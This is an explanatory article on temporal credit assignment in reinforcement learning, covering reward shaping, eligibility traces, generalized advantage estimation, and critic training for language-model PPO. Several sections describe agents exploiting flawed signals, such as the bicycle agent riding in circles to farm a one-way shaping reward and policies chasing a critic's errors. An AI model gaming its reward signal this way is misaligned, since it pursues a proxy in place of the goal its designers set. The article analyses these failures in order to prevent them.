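# Temporal credit assignment for sparse and delayed rewards: how the methods work and whether their signals can be exploited

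## The credit assignment problem, and when a training signal changes the goal

Temporal credit assignment means working out how much each past decision contributed to a later outcome. It is a central problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The problem is hard when rewards are sparse (few steps produce one) or delayed (they come long after the actions that earned them). A chess program may get a single result after forty moves. An agent built on a language model may issue dozens of commands to repair software before the tests pass or fail.

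Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They list six later wordings by other researchers that express roughly the same idea, but they still find the mathematical nature of credit poorly defined. Two related problems are also called credit assignment. The structural problem is to determine which parameters inside a neural network deserve credit, and the multi-agent problem is to determine which of several agents does. The temporal problem concerns one agent and the order of its decisions.

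*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) illustrates the credit assignment problem with a computer learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, then receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. It is very hard to tell which of those movements caused the fall and which helped.

Many remedies score each step before the final reward arrives or separately from it. These scores can greatly speed up learning, but they can also become an exploitable proxy, which the agent can raise without raising the reward its designers care about. Whether that happens depends on how training uses the scores.

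### Key-to-Door

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, introduced a small game that isolates the difficulty. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, rebuilt it on a grid with these rules:

- For 15 steps the agent is in a room with a key. Picking up the key earns nothing.
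- For the next 60 steps it is in a second room, where each apple it collects earns +1.
- In a third room it can open a door for +5, but only if it took the key. The episode ends when the door opens or after 10 steps.

The apples are a deliberate distraction. They give an immediate reward that has nothing to do with the key, and the total varies from episode to episode. Raposo and colleagues trained IMPALA, a standard agent at the time, on this game. It learned to collect all the available apples but did not learn to take the key consistently.

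A hypothetical policy takes the key with probability 0.1, then opens the door with probability 0.8 if it has the key and never opens it otherwise. The door's 5-point reward then adds an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 points per episode. If the policy always took the key, the door would add an average of 4 points.

### States, policies, returns and values

A state, written $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next. In Key-to-Door the state has to include whether the agent holds the key. An action $a_t$ is what the agent does at that step. The policy $\pi$ is its rule of behaviour, a probability for every action in every state:

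$$\pi(a\mid s)=P(a_t=a\mid s_t=s)$$

If we treat the 15 steps in the first room as a single choice, the policy assigns probability 0.1 to "take" and 0.9 to "leave".

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Each reward $r_k$ counts for less the further away it lies:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma=1$, a distant reward counts as much as a near one. The calculations below use $\gamma=1$ unless stated otherwise.

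The value of a state is the return that the policy can expect from there:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t\mid s_t=s\,]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference between the two is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

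Suppose the apples bring in 20 points in every episode. An agent that takes the key can then expect 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24 points, and an agent that leaves it can expect 20. The value of the first room is 20.4, so taking the key has an advantage of 3.6 and leaving it has one of −0.4. A good credit assignment method should recover these advantages. The agent gets no reward when it picks up the key, so they can't be estimated from that step alone.

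Many agents learn through the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected return $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;G_t\Big]$$

In practice, the learning algorithm runs some episodes and averages the updates from them. For each action the agent took, the update shifts the parameters towards making that action more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Every later reward counts towards the action, whether or not the action affected it.

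Key-to-Door illustrates the effect. If one parameter sets the probability of taking the key through a logistic function, and that probability is 0.1, then $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ is +0.9 when the agent takes the key and −0.1 when it leaves it. The table shows the resulting updates, first with the raw return and then with the state's value of 20.4 subtracted from the return.

| Episode | Probability | Update from raw return | Update after subtracting 20.4 |
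|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, opens the door | 0.08 | +22.5 | +4.14 |
| Takes the key, does not open the door | 0.02 | +18 | −0.36 |
| Leaves the key | 0.90 | −2 | +0.04 |
| Average | | +0.36 | +0.36 |

Both columns average 0.36, the correct gradient. In the first column, large updates in opposite directions mostly cancel to leave this small average, but only over many episodes. Subtracting a baseline removes most of the noise. It does not change the average as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and the baseline's contributions cancel.

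### Sampled returns and bootstrapped estimates

A Monte Carlo estimate uses the return of a whole episode. It is unbiased, so its average is right given enough episodes, but it has high variance. The example assumed exactly 20 apples for simplicity, but the total varies in the real game. Five extra apples collected by luck change the return by as much as the door does, and no baseline computed in the first room can predict them.

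How much this matters depends on how much the apple reward varies. Suppose about ten of 100 episodes include the key, and we compare their average return with that of the other episodes. The true difference is 4 points. If the apple total has a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of five apples), the standard error of that comparison is about 1.8, so the key's effect is barely detectable. In a related task of Hung and colleagues, where each apple was worth five points, the distractor reward had a variance of 630. That variance would raise the standard error to 8.4, too large to detect a 4-point difference.

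Hung and colleagues derived the general relation by measuring the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient as the squared length of its average divided by its variance. They found that the variance of the intervening reward enters the denominator, so once that variance is large, the ratio falls in inverse proportion to it. Averaging over more episodes raises the ratio only linearly, so an agent facing twenty times the variance needs about twenty times the episodes. Their experiments with Key-to-Door support this. A recurrent network without discounting learned to fetch the key when the apple reward varied little, but did worse as that variance increased. The delay alone therefore doesn't prevent a standard agent from learning, and what happens during the delay matters at least as much.

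Temporal-difference learning avoids the long noisy sum. It takes the reward of one step, adds the estimated value $\hat V$ of the next state, and compares the result with the old estimate:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error. Updating one estimate from a later estimate is called bootstrapping. It has low variance because a learned value function always gives the same output for the same state, so randomness in the sixty later steps doesn't enter the target.

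The drawback is bias. Early in training, $\hat V$ does not yet reflect the door, so the states with and without the key have the same estimated value. The estimated advantage of taking the key is then 0, while the true advantage is 3.6, and averaging over a million episodes with the same $\hat V$ would still give 0. Only a better value function helps, and the simplest version of the method improves it slowly. When the agent first opens the door, the estimate changes for the state just before it. On the next visit, the change reaches the state before that. At least 60 steps separate the key from the door, so if the agent met identical states every time, it would need more than sixty episodes with the key before the change reached the first room. If the agent takes the key in one episode out of ten, that is more than six hundred episodes in total. If the agent's representation of the state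 leaves out the key, credit for taking it never reaches the first room, because states in the apple room look the same with and without the key.

Discounting also reduces variance and introduces bias, but further training does not remove this bias. Sixty steps before the door opens, the +5 is worth 2.7 points at $\gamma=0.99$, about 0.4 at $\gamma=0.96$ and less than 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent has almost no reason to fetch the key, even with perfect estimates. Designers choose the discount factor partly to make learning stable, but it also determines which delayed rewards the agent will pursue.

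### Better estimates and added rewards

Credit can improve the estimate of a fixed objective, as a baseline or value function does, or it can become part of the reward that the agent maximizes. The two uses can look alike in code because both attach a number to a step, but errors in the credit affect them very differently.

A bad baseline slows learning but doesn't change the goal. If the baseline in the table were 30 instead of 20.4, the individual updates would become erratic, and the update for opening the door would be −4.5. The average update would still be exactly 0.36.

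Suppose we keep the same baseline and add a one-point bonus for picking up the key, as a hint. The average update rises from 0.36 to 0.45, and the agent learns to fetch the key sooner. Now suppose someone welds the door shut. The true gradient drops to zero because the key is useless, but the bonus still produces an average update of 0.09 towards taking it. The agent therefore keeps learning to fetch the key, and more experience only strengthens the habit.

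Bootstrapped values lie between these cases. Because $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ depends on what the agent has just done, an error in it can push the policy the wrong way for as long as the error lasts. But training keeps adjusting $\hat V$ towards the rewards that actually arrive, at least in the states the agent keeps visiting, whereas it never corrects a fixed bonus.

The algorithm that Hung and colleagues proposed shows how thin the line can be. Their agent stores memories, and when it stands at the door and strongly recalls a moment in the key room, the algorithm sends a share of its current value estimate back to that moment. If $i$ is the earlier step and $j$ the step at which the recall happens, the training target for step $i$ becomes

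$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\hat V(s_{i+1})+\alpha\hat V(s_j)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the transported value. One can read the last term equally well as part of a better estimate of the return or, grouped with $r_i$ as the researchers do, as fictitious reward. With this term included, in a task where the agent first had to seek out a coloured square, the learned values in the first phase exceeded the discounted return the agent actually went on to collect. The method solved delayed tasks on which the researchers' other agents failed. On a task that needed only short-term credit, the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it, and the researchers acknowledge that transporting value in such tasks biases the policy's objective.

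Several other methods change the reward. RUDDER moves the final reward to earlier steps, synthetic returns give the agent a learned estimate of distant reward immediately, and process reward models score individual steps of a language model's work. For all of them, it matters whether the added reward changes the best policy.

### The bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) contains the standard warning about shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide a learner towards the behaviour its trainer wants. According to Randløv, the agent learned to balance after about 500 falls on average, with little guidance beyond a penalty for falling. Riding to a distant goal was harder, because an agent that moves at random seldom reaches one. The researchers therefore rewarded the agent whenever it drove towards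 the goal, but did not punish it for driving away.

The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on shaping, quotes the researchers' explanation that the behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On a circle of radius 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and collects reward for it. During the other half it moves the same distance away without penalty, so each lap earns a net reward even though the bicycle ends where it began.

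Three states are enough to reproduce this. An agent moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C either back to A or on to a goal that ends the episode. It loses 1 point on each of the loop's three moves and gains 10 for moving from C to the goal. To encourage progress, a designer adds 2 points for moving from A to B and another 2 for moving from B to C. The table compares this bonus with a version that takes the added points back when the agent returns to A or reaches the goal.

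| Move | True reward | One-way bonus | Bonus that is paid back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| C to goal | +10 | 0 | −4 |
| Total for one lap, true reward included | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| Total from A straight to the goal, true reward included | +8 | +12 | +8 |

With the one-way bonus, every lap before finishing adds a point, so without discounting the best plan is never to finish. Only heavy discounting prevents this. At $\gamma=0.9$, circling forever is worth about 4 points and going straight to the goal about 10, so the agent still finishes. At $\gamma=0.99$, circling is worth 34 and finishing 11.8, so the agent keeps circling. This is a problem for delayed-reward tasks, because long delays call for a discount factor close to 1.

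The last column works because its bonuses are differences between heights assigned to the states, and such differences sum to zero round any loop. Call the three bonuses $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and give state A the height 0, B the height $f_1$ and C the height $f_1+f_2$. The step from C back to A must then carry a bonus of exactly $-(f_1+f_2)$. Any other $f_3$ makes the sum $f_1+f_2+f_3$ nonzero. A positive sum rewards going round the loop, while a negative sum penalizes it, which does harm in a task where the real reward comes from doing laps, such as a delivery route.

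### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this property into a theorem. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Add to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ the quantity

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Then the new reward and the old one have the same best policies. They also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change not of this form may make a worse policy look best, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor and adding a constant.

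The proof that the form is sufficient needs one line of algebra. Add up the shaping rewards of an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1,\dots,s_T$, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two $s_1$ terms cancel, as do those for every later state before the last, so the sum telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term is zero if every final state has zero potential. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as $T$ grows, provided $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy therefore gets the same constant added to its return, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

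Starting the same sum from any later state shows that shaping lowers the action value $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Each action's advantage is also unchanged, because $Q$ and $V$ fall by the same amount.

Suppose the potential in Key-to-Door is 4 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. The agent now earns 4 points as soon as it picks up the key. If it then opens the door, it receives 5 − 4 = 1, for a total of 5. If it fails, it loses the 4 points and ends with 0. The total always equals the true return, but the agent learns that picking up the key is valuable as soon as it does so. If this door is welded shut, the agent loses the 4 points every time, so it gains nothing by fetching the key.

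We chose the potential of 4 because we already knew the answer. Klassen points out in a lecture that the ideal potential is the optimal value function. Using it would make the value of every state zero under the new reward, which would make learning easy, but that function is what the agent is trying to find. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building cruder potentials from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached. For the bicycle, a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would work, because the agent would lose by riding away whatever reward it had gained by riding closer.

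Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its initial action values. This kind of shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about value, and belongs with the methods that improve estimates rather than those that change the objective.

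### Where the guarantee stops

The potential must be zero at the end of the episode to guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the designer of the Key-to-Door potential lets the agent keep its 4 points when the episode ends. If fetching the key also carried a 6-point penalty, the true balance would be 4 − 6 = −2, and the agent should leave the key. The 4 unreturned points raise the balance to +2, so the agent fetches it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this failure, which Grześ had analysed in 2017, and deliberately accepts it in exchange for faster learning. Its reason is that when only the goal carries a reward, the final zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came, so the agent can't learn from those returns. The trade is reasonable only where designers can check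 the final behaviour against the real task.

The discount factor in the shaping reward must also match the one in the objective. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and the current state has a potential of −1. Standing still then earns 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 points per step. This is harmless in a discounted sum, because standing still forever adds up to 1 point, as does every other course of action. But if the training code adds up the rewards without discounting, a thousand idle steps earn 10 points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore corrects a common simplification. Some or even all of the moves round a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but the theorem rules out a policy raising its total discounted return by looping.

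Early in training, individual shaping rewards can mislead a learner even when the theorem applies in full. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows this in a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the agent's distance to the goal, divided by its starting distance. Stepping into the lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, so the agent receives its whole remaining distance as a reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward is 0.5, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. The paper also shows that an episode ending in the lava has the same discounted shaping total as one ending at the goal, so only the task's own reward separates them. An agent that has never reached the goal has had little chance to see that difference.

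Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds when the potential changes over time, which matters for signals that a network learns while the policy is training. A potential that depends on the action as well as the state shifts the values of different actions by different amounts. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add this shift back when it chooses an action. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential of this kind, which would have meant that no hint could change the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the added reward to zero over the course of training.

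### Three questions to ask of an intermediate signal

The theorem covers one family of signals. Most signals that researchers use for long delays are learned, and many are not derived from a potential function. Three questions apply to all of them.

1. **Does the signal sum to the true return?** A constant that depends only on the starting state does no harm. The sum has to use the same discount factor as the objective, and it has to hold for the episodes that the agent will produce later in training, when its behaviour has changed. A signal that passes can be placed on the wrong steps and slow down learning, but the best policy stays the best.

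2. **Can the agent collect it repeatedly?** This decides how bad a failure on the first question can get. One point for a key that the agent can pick up once distorts its choices by at most one point. The bicycle's reward for approaching had no such ceiling, because riding away reset the opportunity at no charge. Loops need not be physical either: any action that restores the conditions for a reward, without giving the earlier reward back, will do.

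3. **What corrects the signal when it is wrong?** Real returns keep correcting a value function. A wrong potential cancels out of the total, so the best policy needs no correction from outside. A fixed bonus has nothing to correct it except a designer who notices the behaviour, as Randløv and Alstrøm did when they saw the circles. With a learned model that hands out rewards, the answer depends on whether its training continues on the new policy's episodes and on whether the true outcome remains part of that training.

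## Credit by recency: eligibility traces and multi-step advantages

The oldest answer to the credit assignment problem is to give the most credit to the most recent decisions. In his 1984 thesis, Richard Sutton described a rule that credits past actions "according to how recently they were made". *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) examines why this heuristic works. One argument for it is that causes usually come shortly before their effects. A walking robot that falls over, for example, probably made its mistake in the last second or two. When the delay is longer, a learned value function can compensate, because an action can receive credit as soon as it leads the agent to a valuable state, without waiting for the reward.

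### How TD(λ) works

One-step temporal-difference learning changes the estimate of only the latest state. Sutton's TD(λ), published in 1988, applies the same error to earlier states as well. It keeps a number for every state, the eligibility trace $e(s)$, which starts each episode at zero. At every step the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, as in one-step learning.
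2. It multiplies every trace by $\gamma\lambda$, then adds 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. It updates every state in proportion to its trace: $\hat V(s)\leftarrow\hat V(s)+\alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s)$.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the traces fade. Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C and receives an unexpected 5 points on leaving C. If all value estimates start at zero, with $\gamma=1$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the traces are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The estimates rise by 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, whereas one-step learning would have raised only the estimate for C.

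This procedure looks backwards from each error to the states that preceded it. The same update has a forward view, which starts from a state and looks ahead to a target called the λ-return:

$$G_t^{\lambda}=\hat V(s_t)+\sum_{i\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^i\,\delta_{t+i}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{n\ge 1}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}$$

The $n$-step return $G_t^{(n)}$ adds up $n$ real rewards and uses the value estimate for everything after them. The $\lambda$-return is a weighted average of these returns. At $\lambda=0.9$, the one-step return has a weight of 0.1, the two-step return 0.09, and so on. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives one-step learning, and $\lambda=1$ gives the Monte Carlo return.

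The two views agree because a visit at step $t$ leaves a trace of 1, which has shrunk to $(\gamma\lambda)^i$ by the time the error $\delta_{t+i}$ arrives. If the value estimates stay fixed while the updates accumulate, these contributions sum to exactly the forward-view update, $\alpha(G_t^\lambda-\hat V(s_t))$. The trace update uses only the present error, so it doesn't have to wait for future rewards as the forward view does. Van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expected Eligibility Traces* that the computation per step does not grow with the delay.

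An accumulating trace grows by 1 on every visit to a state and can become large. If an agent pushes against a wall and stays in one state for 20 steps, the trace of that state reaches 8.8 at $\gamma\lambda=0.9$. With a step size of 0.2, the next update moves the estimate by 1.76 times the error, so the estimate overshoots. In 1996, Satinder Singh and Sutton proposed replacing traces, which reset to 1 on each visit.

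True online TD(λ), which Harm van Seijen and Sutton introduced in 2014, does not require the estimates to stay fixed. It adds a small correction to the value update and uses a "dutch" trace. With one table entry per state, the method multiplies the current state's old trace by a further factor of $1-\alpha$ before adding 1. In the wall example, the trace levels off at about 3.6, and the next error moves the estimate by 0.71 times the error. After every step, the estimates match those the forward view would give from the data so far.

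### Seventy steps from the key to the door

Suppose the agent in Key-to-Door takes the key at step 10 and opens the door at step 80. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the trace from step 10 has shrunk to $0.9^{70}$, about 0.0006, by the time the door opens. A 5-point surprise at the door therefore gives about 0.003 points of direct credit for taking the key.

Bootstrapping makes up the rest over later episodes. The first success raises the estimates of the states near the door. In the next episode, a positive error appears when the agent enters that region, and the traces spread this error further back. If the agent passes through the same states each time, always opens the door and updates with a step size of 1 at the end of each episode, the share of the door's reward that has reached a state $d$ steps earlier after $n$ episodes is

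$$g_n(d)=(1-\lambda)\,g_{n-1}(d-1)+\lambda\,g_n(d-1)$$

with $g_n(0)=1$ after the first success and every share zero before it. The first term bootstraps from the estimate that the previous episode left behind, and the second passes on the new target. At the key, 70 steps back, this gives:

| Successful episodes | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.84 |
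| 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten successes are far fewer than 71, but they still take many episodes when the agent rarely succeeds. The policy from the previous section takes the key and opens the door in 8% of episodes, so it needs about 125 episodes to succeed ten times. A noisy task also requires a much smaller step size, so each success moves the estimates only part of the way to their targets. The RUDDER paper, discussed in the next section, proves that the time temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay.

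A larger λ shortens the wait but adds more noise to the update. Suppose the apple total has a variance of 25, spread evenly and independently over the 60 steps of the apple room, and the value function already predicts the average number of apples. All of this variance enters the update for the key at $\lambda=1$, but lowering λ to 0.9 reduces it to about 0.6. The standard deviation falls by a factor of about six, but the direct signal from the door falls by a factor of 1,600, so a low λ suppresses the useful signal far more than the noise until the door's value has spread back to the key.

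### Generalized advantage estimation

TD(λ) estimates values. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used the same weighting to estimate the advantages that a policy gradient needs:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}(\gamma,\lambda)}=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The errors come from a critic, a network trained to estimate state values. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage estimate is the single error $\delta_t$, which is correct on average only if the critic is correct. At $\lambda=1$, the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the sampled return minus $\hat V(s_t)$. Inaccuracies in the critic then add noise but no bias.

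With an accurate critic, λ hardly limits how far back credit can go. In Key-to-Door, the error when the agent takes the key is 3.6, the action's full true advantage, so the agent gets credit before the door opens. The later errors average zero, so discounting them by λ removes only noise. Schulman and colleagues connect GAE with potential-based shaping by showing that $\delta_t$ equals the reward after shaping with $\hat V$ as the potential. If $\hat V$ is perfect, this shaping turns a delayed effect into an immediate one.

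Discounting with $\gamma$ has a different effect from $\lambda$, though the two appear side by side in the formula. With a perfect critic, $\lambda=0.9$ leaves the key's advantage at 3.6, whereas $\gamma=0.9$ cuts it to about 0.002. More generally, Schulman and colleagues note that $\gamma<1$ biases the gradient of the undiscounted return however good the critic is, while $\lambda<1$ does so only when the critic is wrong.

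Intermediate settings generally worked best in their experiments. Pole balancing worked best with λ between 0.92 and 0.99. A simulated two-legged robot did best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995, and learned a stable gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time. Using only the one-step error gave too much bias. For a robot learning to stand up, however, $\lambda=0.96$ and $\lambda=1$ worked about equally well. The robots received a reward at every step for their speed or the height of their head, so these results support short traces for physical control but provide little evidence about sparse rewards.

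### Why value learning favours recency

Daley and colleagues found that traces that rise and then fall can make value learning fail even on trivial problems. Harry Klopf suggested this shape in 1972 as a model of how neurons learn. A trace of this shape could be matched to the delay in a task. If every effect came exactly 70 steps after its cause, the ideal trace would peak at 70 steps.

The counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The agent stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6. Each update uses the error from the following step instead of the current one. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose the value estimates are +1 and −1. The expected error is −1.18 in the first state and +1.18 in the second. After visiting the first state, the agent is more likely to be in the second, so the average delayed error is $0.4\times(-1.18)+0.6\times1.18=+0.236$.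 The rule therefore raises an estimate that is already too high. With a step size of 1, the gap between the two estimates grows by 21% on every update.

Daley and colleagues proved that value estimates converge whenever the weights on later errors never increase with delay. Such weights are equivalent to an average of $n$-step returns in which no return has a negative weight. If the weights on errors increase at any point, some returns must have negative weights, which can push estimates away from the truth. Some rules that break this condition still converge.

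The exact exponential shape matters less. On a random walk through 19 states, Daley and colleagues compared traces with the same guaranteed rate of convergence. With large step sizes, traces that fell in uneven steps beat the smooth exponential, while traces that stopped after 10 or 20 steps did worse. The benefit seems to come from the long tail, which still gives distant states a little credit. These results concern the stability of value learning and don't establish that the latest action is the most likely cause.

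### Crediting states that could have come before

An ordinary trace covers only the path the agent has just taken. Suppose either of two keys opens a door, and the agent used the first. The trace gives some credit to picking up that key but none to picking up the second, even if the agent carried the second key to the same door in earlier episodes.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the trace of the current episode with the average trace over all the ways of reaching the present state:

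$$z(s)=\mathbb{E}[\,e_t\mid s_t=s\,]$$

A second learned function predicts this average, and every error then updates all the states that tend to precede the current one. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) interprets this as planning backwards. The idea also mirrors the successor representation, which predicts the states the agent will visit next. *Predecessor Features* (2022) formalizes the relation.

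In a small grid where the agent moved at random and the final square gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, the first reward came in the seventh episode. One-step learning then updated one state, TD(λ) updated the states along that episode's path, and expected traces also updated those along the paths of the six unrewarded episodes. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that expected traces give the same average update as ordinary traces, with variance that is never higher, provided the state contains everything relevant to the future. In a task where up to 128 parallel chains led to the same final state, the error of TD(λ) grew quickly with the number of chains, while expected traces did much better. Expected traces also sped up learning on Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, the two Atari games the researchers tried.

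The method does more to spread credit across states than to extend it further back in time. An average of fading traces still fades, so at $\lambda=0.9$ a key 70 steps back gets about 0.0006 of the error whether or not the agent used it this time. Learned averages also lose some of the protection that long traces offer when the features describe states imperfectly. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that, with linear features, pure expected traces generally reach the same final estimates as one-step learning, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The researchers therefore let users mix expected traces with ordinary ones.

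### Time as a stand-in for causation

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that TD(λ) measures relevance only by time. The problem is severe in Key-to-Door. Nothing the agent does in the apple room affects whether the door opens, but the last step there comes only about five steps before it does. At $\lambda=0.9$, that step receives 0.59 of the TD error at the door, nearly a thousand times the share that picking up the key receives.

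The misplaced credit does less harm than one might conclude from these numbers. For an action that doesn't affect the door, the errors from successes and failures balance over many episodes, so the policy gradient doesn't systematically push the policy towards that action. The misplaced credit does add noise, and it takes longer for the real cause to be credited. Harutyunyan and colleagues call time "a reasonable proxy for cause-and-effect" but propose learning relevance from experience instead, which a later section covers.

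Learning relevance requires training another model, which can also be wrong, while a trace needs one multiplication and one addition per entry. Recency is therefore a sensible default when effects follow quickly or the critic is good. It works poorly when a long delay is full of unrelated rewards and the critic has not yet learned which early states matter.

### What an agent can exploit

A trace adds no reward, so the true rewards still define the objective, and the agent can't collect extra reward by going in circles, as the bicycle agent did. The trace only determines how strongly each error changes earlier estimates or action probabilities.

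An inaccurate critic can nevertheless mislead the policy. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and the critic overrates a side room by 2 points. Entering the room produces a false error of +2, and leaving it $k$ steps later produces −2. The action of entering therefore gets a false advantage of

$$2-2\lambda^k$$

At $\lambda=1$, the two errors cancel. At $\lambda=0.9$, a five-step visit leaves a net error of 0.8 points, and a twenty-step visit leaves almost 1.8. The policy will learn to enter the room and stay there for as long as the critic overrates it. Schulman and colleagues warn that this kind of bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

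The false advantage shrinks as the critic learns from the returns of those visits, at a speed that depends on how the critic is trained. With one-step updates, each estimate inside the room is adjusted mostly toward other estimates in the room, so the correction has to spread back from the exit. Training on full returns applies the correction to every visited state at once. Neither method removes the effect of a discount factor below 1.

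### Traces and critics in language-model training

In reinforcement learning for language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) is usually an action, and the reward comes only at the end of the answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, applies GAE to this setup. The delays are much longer than in Key-to-Door. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

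At these lengths, ordinary values of λ almost eliminate the final reward's effect on early tokens. A token 1,000 places before the end receives 0.00004 of the final error at $\lambda=0.99$, and practically nothing at 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies the same decay in the targets used to train critics and recommends training the critic with $\lambda=1$. The policy update can keep a smaller value, and *VAPO* (2025) reports that the earlier paper used 0.95. *VAPO* also trains the critic before reinforcement learning begins, because developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and predicts the outcome of unfinished ones badly. Without this initial training, PPO on long answers could collapse into producing short, poor ones.

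A later remedy adapts λ to the length $L$ of the answer:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{cL}$$

With $c=0.4$, λ is 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000. In both cases the first token receives about 8% of the final error. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compared this rule with fixed values. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on held-out problems then fell markedly. With λ set to 1, training avoided the fall but was slower, and the length-dependent rule gave the best compromise. The fall would be expected if the policy were following its critic's errors, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

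Other projects avoid the decay by setting both $\gamma$ and λ to 1. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero improved substantially using plain PPO with these values, and the main experiments of *TPPO* (2026) also use them. Keeping $\gamma$ at 1 also avoids unintentionally rewarding brevity as well as correctness. At $\gamma=0.999$, a correct answer would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens but 0.007 after 5,000.

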